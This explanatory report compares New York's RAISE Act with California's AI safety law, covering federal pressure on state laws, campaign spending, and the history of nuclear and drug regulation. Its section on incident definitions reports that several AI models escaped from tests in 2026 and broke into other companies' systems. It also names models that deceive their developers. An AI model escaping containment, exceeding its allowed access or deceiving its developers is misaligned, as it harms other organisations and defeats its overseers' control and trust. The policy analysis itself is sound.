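Both houses of New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, after making the legislature agree to replace most of it. In this practice, known as "chapter amendments", the governor signs the original bill and legislative leaders promise to pass a second one with the changes. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* reports that Hochul has used it on about one bill in seven, more than any earlier governor. The practice moves the decisive bargaining behind closed doors after the public vote, when companies have only one person to persuade.

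Hochul's opening offer copied California's law almost word for word, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Legislators won back a shorter reporting deadline, more detailed safety frameworks and a new oversight office. Hochul signed the final text in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | California, vetoed 2024 | California, enacted 2025 | New York, as passed 2025 | New York, as enacted 2026 |
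|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers that spent over $100 million on training | Developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Outside audits | Yearly | None | None | None |
| Deadline to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
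| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| New oversight body | Nine-member board | None | None | Office in the Department of Financial Services |

California's vetoed bill would have allowed a first penalty of up to $100 million for a model whose training computation cost $1 billion, if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The enacted laws allow $1 million, which is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company subject to the main duties. New York's original bill would also have let the attorney general ask a court to order a developer to comply, but the final version does not.

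Hochul's stated reason was that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". This is a fair criticism of the ban, because nobody had defined how much risk was unreasonable. But her reason does not explain why the penalties fell by 90%, or why revenue replaced computing cost as the test for coverage. City & State points out that some developers spend billions of investors' money and have little revenue. New York still requires them to report incidents, but the attorney general can seek the law's main penalties only from large developers.

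*Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) attributes the governor's changes to pressure from technology companies and other interested parties. That meets one of the two conditions for regulatory capture described earlier, but the other, harm to the public interest, is disputed. Tech:NYC (2025), a trade group, welcomed the alignment with California because companies now face clearer expectations across state lines.

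The narrower definition of an incident may matter more than the penalties. New York's original bill counted a model acting on its own, or the theft of its weights (the numbers that determine what it does), if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. The enacted version counts a theft or a loss of control only if it kills or injures somebody. Separate categories cover large-scale catastrophes and models that deceive their own developers in a way that makes such a catastrophe more likely. If a model escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems, as several did in the summer of 2026, its developer would probably not have to report it unless somebody was hurt or the model had deceived its developer.

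### New York's oversight office and who pays for it

The new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) sits inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers, and reports to that department's superintendent. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text, does not specify who appoints the office's head, or give the head a fixed term or protection from removal. The governor nominates the superintendent and the state Senate confirms the choice, though Hochul appointed an acting superintendent in September 2025, according to InsureReinsure's *NYDFS Announces Leadership Change* (2025). The governor therefore has strong influence over the office. Hochul herself announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, in September 2026. Gilman is a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at an AI security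 company.

California's abandoned board had more formal independence. Its members could not take instructions from anyone or have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. But whoever appointed a member could dismiss that member at any time, so the governor could have replaced his five appointees if he disliked their decisions.

DIGIT will receive incident reports and quarterly summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. It is a regulator as well as a testing body because it can write rules, including new reporting requirements. It cannot block a model for being dangerous, and only the attorney general can sue for the law's main penalties. *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James created a unit to enforce the law in November 2026.

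From 2028, DIGIT must send the governor and the legislative leaders of both parties a yearly report that includes anonymised information on incidents. A governor could not lawfully cancel the report to keep incidents quiet, whereas officials in Washington could order the federal testing centre to stop its assessments. DIGIT's legal duties do not include promoting growth, but in EIN Presswire's *In the Finger Lakes Region, Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium*, the governor says the office will keep New Yorkers safe online "while protecting New York's position" as a state that invests in innovation.

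Large developers pay for DIGIT through a levy, as drug companies and nuclear operators do for their federal regulators. The department charges each large developer a pro rata share of the direct and indirect costs of administering the law. A developer that has not paid may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state.

The law does not specify how to calculate the shares. Suppose the office costs $10 million a year, the same as the federal testing centre's regular allocation, and three developers qualify, with revenues of $60 billion, $30 billion and $10 billion. Equal shares would be about $3.3 million each. Shares proportional to revenue would be $6 million, $3 million and $1 million. If the largest developer left New York, the other two would pay $7.5 million and $2.5 million, and the office would still have its $10 million.

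The levy protects the office from a legislature looking for savings, but not from a superintendent who decides to hire few people, because it covers only what the department spends. Having so few payers is also risky, because in the example one company supplies 60% of the budget and the staff know which one. The company cannot lawfully reduce its share by complaining, but its lobbyists can argue that the office is too expensive, and they have more reason to do so than taxpayers who each contribute a few cents.

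New York is also building technical capacity outside the office. A new centre at Binghamton University, a state university, will evaluate advanced models and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, $55 million in donations and capital supports the project.

### The federal order and its conditions on money

On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed, Trump issued an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. The order created an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that conflict with this policy (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that the order does not itself override any state law. A federal agency or a court would have to act first.

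States that do not comply with the order could also lose broadband funding that Congress had already approved, Government Technology reports. The order tells the commerce secretary to identify "onerous" state AI laws and, as far as federal law allows, withhold part of the broadband funding from states that have them. It also tells other agencies to look for grants to which they could attach similar terms.

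The federal government cannot order a state legislature to repeal a law, but it can threaten to cut funding for things the state's voters want. The threat is especially effective against safety laws, because a state that defies it bears the whole loss of funding but gets only part of the law's benefit. Suppose New York expects $300 million in grants and sees a 40% chance of losing them because of its AI law, an expected loss of $120 million. Suppose also that the law would prevent $1 billion of harm, spread evenly across the country. New York has about 6% of the American population, so its residents would gain about $60 million. Legislators who counted only their own residents would give up the law, even though it was worth far more to the country than the grants were to New York.

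The Constitution limits this method. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. In 2012 the court ruled that Congress could not threaten states with the loss of all their existing Medicaid money, because that left them no real choice. Congress also has to state its conditions clearly, and it attached none about AI laws when it created the broadband programme in 2021. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposal linking broadband money to a pause on state AI laws. The order sets much the same condition without a vote in Congress, which makes it vulnerable in court. But a governor planning next year's budget may comply rather than wait for a ruling.

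So far the threat has not stopped the largest states. California's law has been in force since January 2026. New York opened its registration portal in November, and Illinois has passed a law, effective in January 2027, that requires the independent audits California gave up. The order may have discouraged legislators elsewhere from proposing bills, but that would be much harder to detect. Congress has not passed a national law to replace the state laws, although several proposals, including Anthropic's draft federal bill, would override some of them.

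### One national rule or several state ones

The case for a single national rule begins with the fact that a developer trains one model and sells it everywhere. If New York requires a change that alters or delays the model, people in Texas are affected too, though they cannot vote in New York. A White House official told Spangler that "the most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy". Separate laws also increase compliance costs. From January a developer will have 72 hours to report an incident in New York and 15 days in California, and will need an independent audit in Illinois. The dangers that concern legislators most, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, are also matters of national security, on which federal agencies have classified information that state offices lack.

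The states' main reply is that there is no national rule to choose. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) justified acting partly by citing "the absence of a comprehensive federal AI policy framework" and asked legislators to align the law with federal standards if Congress adopts any. Both states' laws already partly provide for this. State officials can let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead if it is at least as strict. The laws also conflict less than "patchwork" suggests. They share most of their definitions, and a company that reports every incident within 72 hours meets California's deadline as well.

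That last point also helps the White House, because it means the strictest state sets the deadline for everyone. But this is a reason for Congress to pass a national law, and the executive order threatens state laws before Congress has passed one. If the order succeeded before Congress acted, developers in California and New York would have no binding duty to publish a safety framework. Members of Congress who wanted a weak national law could then get most of what they wanted without passing anything. When Congress does write a law, the main dispute will be whether states may set stricter requirements than the national ones.

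### Campaign money and public opinion

AI companies and their critics spent heavily on the 2026 elections to influence that decision. Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours a single national standard, announced in August 2025 that it had more than $100 million in backing. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

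Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) found that the industry's groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well, but that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, so a group's record also depended on its candidates' party. The results are therefore weak evidence that voters rewarded support for AI safety, but better evidence that a legislator can survive the industry's spending, which may matter more when a governor or member of Congress next decides on a bill.

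Public opinion pushes towards more caution. In a poll that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC published in October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8% said too slowly. The question was about the pace of AI, so the result does not show how many people want their state to regulate AI or would give up broadband money to keep a state law.

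The two governors have also become more cautious. In July 2026 Hochul ordered a year-long halt to construction of large data centres. In September, after the break-ins by escaped models, she said New York might look into requiring an AI "kill switch". Newsom has also proposed one, two years after he vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down.

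## Nuclear regulation in the United States: promotion and safety separated, then drawn closer

A president can only put outside pressure on state governments, but appoints the heads of federal regulators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, long had most of the safeguards that the American AI testing centre lacks. It had a statutory safety mandate, funding from industry, and several commissioners who served fixed terms and were protected from removal. Since 2024 Congress and the White House have weakened several of these safeguards, partly because AI data centres need more electricity.

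### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had to both encourage a civilian nuclear industry and protect the public from it. An engineer there who found a flaw in a reactor design was therefore holding up a programme that the agency's leaders wanted to succeed. In the 1960s a growing number of critics argued that the commission's rules on radiation, reactor safety, plant siting and the environment were too weak. By 1974, according to the NRC's account of its history, supporters of nuclear power agreed with the critics that separate agencies should do the two jobs. The supporters stood to gain from the split, because a safety approval from a technology's promoter reassures few people.

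President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, splitting up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Research and development went to an agency that became part of the new Energy Department in 1977. Regulation went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened on 19 January 1975 with what an NRC document calls "only one mission", the adequate protection of public health, safety and the environment. Wellock and Boyle (2025), historians at the NRC and the Energy Department, give the first detailed account of how the Act passed. The EU's AI Office today has a double role similar to the Atomic Energy Commission's, promoting AI as well as regulating it.

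### What the new regulator received

The NRC may license a reactor only if it has reasonable assurance of "adequate protection" for the public. Congress never defined the phrase. *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (White 2024), a report for a group that promotes advanced reactors, notes that the standard does not require the NRC to eliminate all risk. But the NRC must require adequate protection whatever it costs, and it weighs costs only when deciding whether to require more.

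Five commissioners run the agency, and no more than three may belong to one party. They serve five-year terms, one of which ends each year, so a new president would normally have to wait to change the majority. Under the 1974 Act, a president may dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commissioners also get outside advice from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that Congress wrote into law in 1957.

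The industry pays for nearly all of the NRC's budget. Operators of existing plants pay a yearly charge, and companies that apply for licences pay by the hour for the staff's time. These fees remove one motive for cutting the budget, but Congress still decides each year how much the NRC may spend and can cut that amount.

### A number for acceptable risk

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The official inquiry told the NRC to explain better how safe a reactor has to be. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* traces what followed. The advisory committee proposed trial numbers in 1980, the commissioners tested a revised set for two years from 1983, and in August 1986 they adopted a final policy with two numerical limits:

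- For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
- For people living within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

The commissioners chose 0.1% because it was low enough that people near a plant would have no special reason to worry. To turn the percentage into a usable limit, the NRC's staff have traditionally assumed that accidents kill 5 in every 10,000 Americans a year, which puts the limit at 5 in 10 million. In a town of 2,000 people beside a reactor, other accidents would kill about one resident a year, and a reactor exactly at the limit would kill one every thousand years on average.

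White recalculated the limits with newer data.

| | Background risk of death in a year | Limit at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents, traditional figure | 5 in 10,000 | 5 in 10 million |
| Accidents, 2022 | 6.8 in 10,000 | 6.8 in 10 million |
| Cancer, traditional figure | 2 in 1,000 | 2 in 1 million |
| Cancer, 2022 | 1.4 in 1,000 | 1.4 in 1 million |

The accident figure rose after 2016 mainly because more people died of drug overdoses. If the NRC used the 2022 figure, it would tolerate a reactor 36% more dangerous because of a change unrelated to reactors. White doubts that overdoses should be counted, because the policy refers to accidents to which Americans are "generally exposed". The staff have kept the traditional figure, which avoids the problem.

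Nobody can measure a risk of 5 in 10 million by watching a power plant, so the staff derived a limit on something engineers can calculate, the yearly chance of a large release of radioactive material before the neighbours can evacuate. A study of the Surry plant in Virginia had estimated that in a severe release of this kind, a person nearby would have about a 3% chance of dying promptly. The staff divided the permitted risk by that chance:

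0.0000005 / 0.03 ≈ 0.000017

This equals roughly one release per 60,000 years of operation, which the staff cautiously rounded to one per 100,000 years. They use a second limit, a one in 10,000 chance per year, for severe damage to the reactor core, which can happen without a large release.

These substitutes are practical, but they can diverge from the original goal. The 1986 policy also suggested that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million years. The staff spent years trying to define a large release, but gave up in 1993 after finding that any definition would make the guideline far stricter than the health goals. The calculated risks can also change substantially when they are recalculated. An older critique by the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, compared Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and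 owner. The first calculations made an accident at Watts Bar about 13 times as likely as one at Sequoyah. After some recalculation, it was only twice as likely.

The two goals also don't account for the size of a disaster. Because they limit the risk to each person, they are no stricter near a city than in a desert. A plant at the cancer limit would cause an average of one death a century if 5,000 people lived within ten miles, and one a year if 500,000 did. Neither goal covers land left uninhabitable.

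### What the safety goals decided

The goals have never bound a reactor owner directly. Under the 1986 policy, they could not replace the NRC's ordinary regulations or serve as the only basis for a licensing decision. In 1990 the commissioners added that the estimates were too uncertain to use as licensing requirements. A sample of plants had done better than the health goals, but the commissioners thought this might or might not mean that the regulations were too strict.

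The goals have had more effect on the NRC's own power to demand improvements. If a plant already provides adequate protection, the NRC may order a safety upgrade only when the upgrade would substantially increase safety and justify its cost. Staff use the goals to screen proposed upgrades, and a plant whose risk is already far below the goals' limits has little room for a substantial increase in safety.

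After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, the NRC's staff recommended new filters for American plants with similar containment buildings. These plants had vents to relieve pressure, and the filters proposed in 2012 would catch radioactive material leaving through them. The staff estimated that the filters would cost more than their quantifiable benefits were worth, but thought that benefits they could not quantify justified them. They dropped the idea in 2015. In *Evaluation of the Containment Protection and Release Reduction*, Satorius (2015) told the commissioners that the staff's simulations produced no prompt deaths and that the cancer risk was less than a tenth of the goal even without filters. The commissioners voted 3 to 1 against asking the public about the upgrades, according to Markey's office (2015), which called the decision a safety failure.

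The simulations were careful, and the staff favoured cheaper measures to cool a damaged core with water. But the filters would also have reduced land contamination, a benefit that the goals exclude, and the analysis left out sabotage and terrorism. The NRC had adopted the threshold to explain how safe a reactor should be, but it had become a reason to require nothing more.

The staff's draft of Part 53, a new licensing system for advanced reactors, would have given the goals legal force. All four commissioners then in office rejected that provision in votes released in 2024. Christopher Hanson, then the chair, thought it might be "unnecessarily inflexible" for designs very different from existing ones. Under the final version of March 2026, applicants propose their own measures of overall risk and show that their designs meet them (Campbell 2026, *What Part 53 Previews For Future Rulemakings*).

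### The case that the NRC was too cautious

Critics argue that the NRC protected the public from small nuclear risks by leaving it exposed to larger ones from other fuels. In its 1980 work on safety goals, the advisory committee estimated that a coal plant's pollution causes between 10 and 200 deaths for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, a little more than a large reactor generates in a year. If a slow review delays a reactor for a year and coal supplies the power, those deaths result from the review. The estimate is old, and gas, which is cleaner, now often replaces coal. Even so, nobody would count these deaths when judging whether the NRC had done its job.

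The critics' best-known evidence is the construction record. Companies completed 133 of the civilian reactors that the government authorised between 1954 and 1978. Only two of those authorised since have entered commercial operation. The American Action Forum, a think tank, counts two approvals under the licensing framework in use since 1989, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026).

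Individual applications have been slow and costly. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for a licence for two reactors in March 2008 and received it almost four years later. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent more than $500 million preparing its first design for approval. It applied at the end of 2016 and received final certification in January 2023. Joe Dominguez, chief executive of Constellation, the largest American operator of nuclear plants, complained in 2025 of "answering silly questions, not the important ones".

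The count of finished reactors is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies abandoned most of the projects the NRC approved. Between 2012 and 2018 it licensed 14 large reactors at eight sites. Only the two at Vogtle produce power, and they cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. Cheap gas and high building costs ended most of the other projects. NuScale's first U.S. project ended ten months after certification, after the expected price of its electricity rose by about half. Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC from 2012 to 2014, has long argued that cost is the main obstacle to new nuclear power.

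But part of the cost came from regulation. A company pays interest while it waits for a decision, and far more if the rules change after building starts. White cites a Congressional Budget Office study that identified changing requirements as a major source of delay in the 1970s. The critics have therefore shown that the NRC was slow and that the delays were expensive, but not that companies would have built many more reactors under a faster regulator.

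### Congress changes the mission statement

Congress acted on the complaint in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which large majorities of both parties supported. The act required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would be "efficient" and would not "unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. In January 2025 the commissioners adopted a statement that describes the agency as protecting the public by "enabling" the safe use and deployment of nuclear technology.

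The Act weakened one safeguard, the NRC's single-purpose mandate. But it kept the adequate protection standard, and the word "unnecessarily" lets the NRC impose any limit that safety requires. Like the British growth duty, the new mission requires officials to consider the drawbacks of caution without specifying how much weight to give them. Elected legislators made the change openly, by voting on a published text.

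### The executive order of May 2025

On 23 May 2025 Trump signed an order that went much further. *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), published in the Federal Register, accuses the NRC of trying to "insulate Americans from the most remote risks" without regard for the cost. It tells the agency to consider, alongside safety, the benefits of nuclear power to the economy and national security. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) describes this as "balancing" safety concerns with those benefits. The order also sets a target of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050 and names AI among the industries that need the power.

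Under the order, the NRC must decide on a new reactor within 18 months and on the continued operation of an old one within a year. These deadlines pause only if the applicant is at fault. Drug regulators have worked to review deadlines for decades, so deadlines don't necessarily make a regulator careless. But the order added no equally firm measure of safety, so NRC staff face the same problem of one-sided measurement described earlier for British regulators.

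Caps on hourly fees enforce the deadlines, which turns the industry levy into a source of pressure. Suppose the NRC charges $300 an hour and may bill at most 20,000 hours ($6 million) for a review. If an unusual design needs another 5,000 hours, the NRC cannot charge the applicant for that $1.5 million of work, so its managers have a financial reason to stop asking questions. The order justifies the caps by arguing that hourly billing rewards delay. That argument is weak because Congress sets the NRC's total budget, which does not grow when reviews take longer, but applicants still benefit from a predictable bill.

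The NRC's operational independence suffered most. In 2025 Trump told it to rewrite nearly all its regulations within 18 months, dictated which subjects the rules would cover, and brought the White House budget office and a team from the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting group, into the drafting. When President Ronald Reagan ordered agencies to analyse the costs of major rules in 1981, the NRC did not have to comply because it was independent, though it chose to follow the spirit of the order. Gregory Jaczko, who chaired the NRC under President Barack Obama, called Trump's nuclear orders a guillotine for the country's nuclear safety system.

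### The dismissal of Christopher Hanson

When Trump signed the order, the White House said it would not remove or replace any of the five commissioners, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*. Three weeks later, on 13 June, Trump dismissed Hanson in an email from a White House official that gave no cause. Hanson, a Democrat whose term ran until 2029, called the dismissal contrary to the law. A White House spokeswoman replied that the president may remove employees of his own executive branch.

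Removal protection did not prevent Hanson's dismissal, and without that protection the fixed term lost most of its value. The Supreme Court has since ended removal protection of this kind. Hanson was not an obvious obstacle to the industry, since he had voted a year earlier against making the safety goals binding. This made his dismissal more worrying for the remaining commissioners, who could not tell which decisions would keep them in office.

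The NRC's multi-member structure held up better. In May 2026 Bradley Crowell, a Democratic commissioner, told a congressional hearing that the NRC had lost its most senior people and would replace them with "interns and fellows". A single agency head chosen by the president would have been less likely to say this in public. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the White House still proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time jobs in its 2027 budget. A levy on the industry pays for those jobs, but it had not protected the staff.

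### New rules on radiation and review

In the best-known change under the order, the NRC proposed in July 2026 to drop the principle that radiation doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. American rules limit a nuclear worker to 5 rem (a unit of radiation dose) a year and a member of the public to 0.1 rem. ALARA adds a duty to reduce doses further where reasonable. The proposal would require specific precautions that become stricter as a worker's likely dose rises.

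Ho Nieh, who became chairman in January 2026, compares ALARA to a road with a 55-mile-an-hour speed limit and a second rule to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable. Under ALARA, designers of new reactors cannot know when they have done enough. In Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist, said the principle was fair but in practice forced companies to take ever stricter measures. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replied that without it companies would lose the incentive to maintain practices that protect people. Nieh attributed the reforms to an "urgent demand for more electricity" and named artificial intelligence first among its causes.

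Nieh also said that the NRC was not lowering the bar on safety (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*). The proposal does not loosen the main limits, though it would let some workers exceed the usual dose in special circumstances. Below the limits, workers' safety depends on how companies behave. On a common estimate, each rem adds about 5 in 10,000 to a person's lifetime chance of dying of cancer. A thousand workers who received 0.1 rem a year for 30 years would suffer about 1.5 extra cancer deaths, and at 1 rem a year about 15. Both doses are well within the legal limit. *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) notes that it is far harder to tell which cancers radiation has caused at low doses, so neither side can settle the matter by counting cases.

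That estimate assumes that risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe level. Trump's order called this model flawed and told the NRC to reconsider it. The NRC did so but kept the model because it found too little evidence for a safe threshold. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) points out that this makes the proposal easier to defend in court, since the agency had reached the same conclusion in a review that ended in 2021. The NRC's duty to justify a rule with evidence therefore limited what the president could get from it, even after he had dismissed a commissioner. The result is still slightly odd, because the agency accepts that lower doses are safer but would stop requiring companies to seek them.

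Three further rules followed in the autumn:

- In October the NRC let applicants reuse safety data from reactors that the energy and defence departments have tested. Critics feared that this would bypass civilian review, and the NRC added a clause confirming that its safety standards still apply.
- On 3 November it published strict deadlines for hearings at which opponents challenge a licence. After objections it dropped a plan to restrict representation by people who are not lawyers, according to the National Law Review's *US Nuclear Regulatory Commission Issues Final Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2026).
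- On 17 November it narrowed the work of the expert advisory committee to what the law requires, with a focus on "novel or noteworthy" issues. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee would lose its right to recommend a new rule and receive an answer within 90 days.

The rule on the advisory committee takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December. It weakens a safeguard little known outside the industry. The committee only advises, but it can raise problems the commissioners have not asked about, as it did in 1979 when it recommended numerical safety goals. Its chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change.

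### What AI writers take from nuclear power

People who write about AI have drawn opposite lessons from this history. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm backs the super PAC Leading the Future, treats it as a warning against caution. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) blames the failure to build nuclear power on a large scale on the precautionary principle, the idea that people should restrain a technology until they know it is safe. Andreessen calls this failure perhaps Western society's most catastrophic mistake in his lifetime, and argues that slowing AI would also cause deaths.

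By contrast, *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), written for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that the race to build AI has become a justification for weakening nuclear safety. Nieh's explanation of the reforms gives this view some support, though complaints about slow licensing are much older than the demand from data centres.

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) also proposes a numerical limit. Developers would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use that figure to set capability thresholds, such as a model's ability to help make a biological weapon. The NRC similarly starts from a risk of death and derives a limit on core damage. The paper recommends basing most decisions on the capability thresholds because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable.

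The comparison with AI weakens at this step. Nuclear engineers can estimate a plant's risk by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, yet they have reached very different figures for two plants of the same design. AI developers have no comparable failure records. Much of the danger from AI also comes from deliberate misuse, and the NRC's analysis of the Fukushima filters excluded deliberate attacks.

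The 0.1% rule would also work badly for AI, because it protects people who live near a particular nuclear plant. If a regulator applied the limit of 5 in 10 million to all 340 million or so Americans, it would allow an average of 170 deaths a year. An AI system with about a one in 6,000 chance each year of killing a million people would cause the same average number of deaths, and few voters would accept that risk. A limit for AI would have to cover the size of the worst accident as well as the risk to each person.

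Licensing also fits the two technologies differently. A reactor stays in one place for decades, and its owner cannot start it without the NRC's permission. An AI developer can release a new model every few months, and if it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them. An 18-month review is fast for a reactor, but an AI developer would probably replace its model several times in that period.

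## Drug regulation: industry fees and review deadlines

The NRC's new deadlines are too recent to know how they will affect safety. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a medicine in the United States, has worked to deadlines for more than 30 years, and the companies it regulates now pay for most of its drug reviews. Researchers have used the FDA's records of problems with approved drugs to test whether hurried decisions turn out worse, and they still disagree.

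### The bargain of 1992

In 1991 the FDA took an average of 33 months to review a new drug, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Companies wanted to start selling sooner, and patients' groups, including AIDS activists, wanted treatments sooner. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies began paying fees to the FDA. In return, the agency hired staff with the money and accepted time limits on its reviews.

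The review period starts when a company submits its application. The FDA has ten months to review an ordinary drug, down from 12 originally, and six months for a priority drug, which treats a serious condition or greatly improves on existing treatments. It aims to meet these deadlines for 90% of applications. The deadline is only for a decision, which can be a refusal. No law requires the FDA to be on time, but Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, point out that missing the goals could have cost it tens of millions of dollars in fees.

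For the year to September 2026, FDA charged $4,682,003 for a drug application with new clinical data and $442,213 a year for each eligible approved product, according to the Federal Register. Fees paid for $1.36 billion of the $1.76 billion the agency spent on drug reviews in fiscal 2025, or 77%, according to FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. In 2008 they covered about half.

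To protect the public share of funding, Congress lets the FDA collect the fees only if the agency spends at least as much tax money on drug reviews as it did in 1997, adjusted for inflation. The minimum for fiscal 2025 was $288 million, and the agency spent $399 million. This rule prevents Congress from replacing all the tax money with fees. But the minimum rises only with inflation, so the companies' share can keep growing as the programme expands.

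### A law that expires every five years

The fee law lasts five years at a time, and the current version expires on 30 September 2027. If Congress does not renew it by then, the FDA will lose its authority to collect the fees, as the biotechnology trade group BIO (2026) points out. The agency ended fiscal 2025 with enough fee money in reserve to last about 11.5 weeks. Legislators who dislike part of a renewal therefore have a strong reason to pass it anyway.

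The FDA and the drug industry negotiate an agreement before each renewal of the fee program. American Action Forum's *Primer* describes these as five-year agreements that pair fees with performance goals and public reporting. The current one also pays for 352 new positions. Companies therefore have a say in the regulator's budget, how it spends the money, and its performance goals. Other regulated industries usually have to lobby for each of these separately.

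Consulting the companies is reasonable because they know where reviews get stuck and they pay the fees. Patients and the public can take part too. In May 2025 the FDA invited comments and announced a public meeting on the next renewal. But the AI Now Institute notes that the agency meets with the industry far more often than with the public, and that trade associations also attend the public meetings.

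### Drugs approved just before the deadline

The best-known test of the deadlines is *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn. They compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times under the same law. Comparing drugs from before and after 1992 would have been unreliable, because medicine and safety monitoring also changed over those years. The researchers looked for signs that the FDA had missed something, mainly companies withdrawing a drug for safety reasons and new "black-box" warnings, the most serious kind on an American drug label.

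In the original results, 14% of drugs approved near a deadline later had one of these two problems, compared with 3% of the others. FDA staff then found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted omitting "four or five" black-box warnings but replied that the FDA's records also had errors. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for drugs approved between 1993 and 2005. Of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15% had a serious problem, compared with 5% of the 226 others.

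Researchers often report such differences as odds ratios. The odds of a problem are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's. The rounded percentages give an odds ratio of about 5.3 before the correction and 3.4 after it:

(0.15 / 0.85) / (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 3.4

The gap remained large, but the percentages represent only about 13 drugs with problems among those approved near a deadline and 11 among the others. If the drugs approved near a deadline had done as well as the others, four or five of them would have had problems. The finding therefore depends on eight or nine extra drugs, and misclassifying a few would matter a great deal.

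The FDA immediately disputed the finding. Its own statistics showed somewhat more withdrawals among drugs approved just before the deadline, but not enough to rule out chance, CTV News reported. Janet Woodcock, the agency's drug chief, said it would not approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse. More recent figures support her point that the agency can refuse. According to preliminary data on applications filed in fiscal 2024, the FDA approved 76% of those for priority drugs and 68% of the rest in the first round of review.

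In the larger 2011 study, Carpenter and three new co-authors first looked at when the FDA approved 1,034 drugs between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month limit for priority drugs, a drug still under review was eight times as likely to be approved in month six as in month four. By month eight the approval rate had dropped nearly twelvefold. Drugs submitted before the law showed no such peak. When the limit for ordinary drugs moved from 12 months to ten, the peak moved with it, which is strong evidence that the deadline caused the peak.

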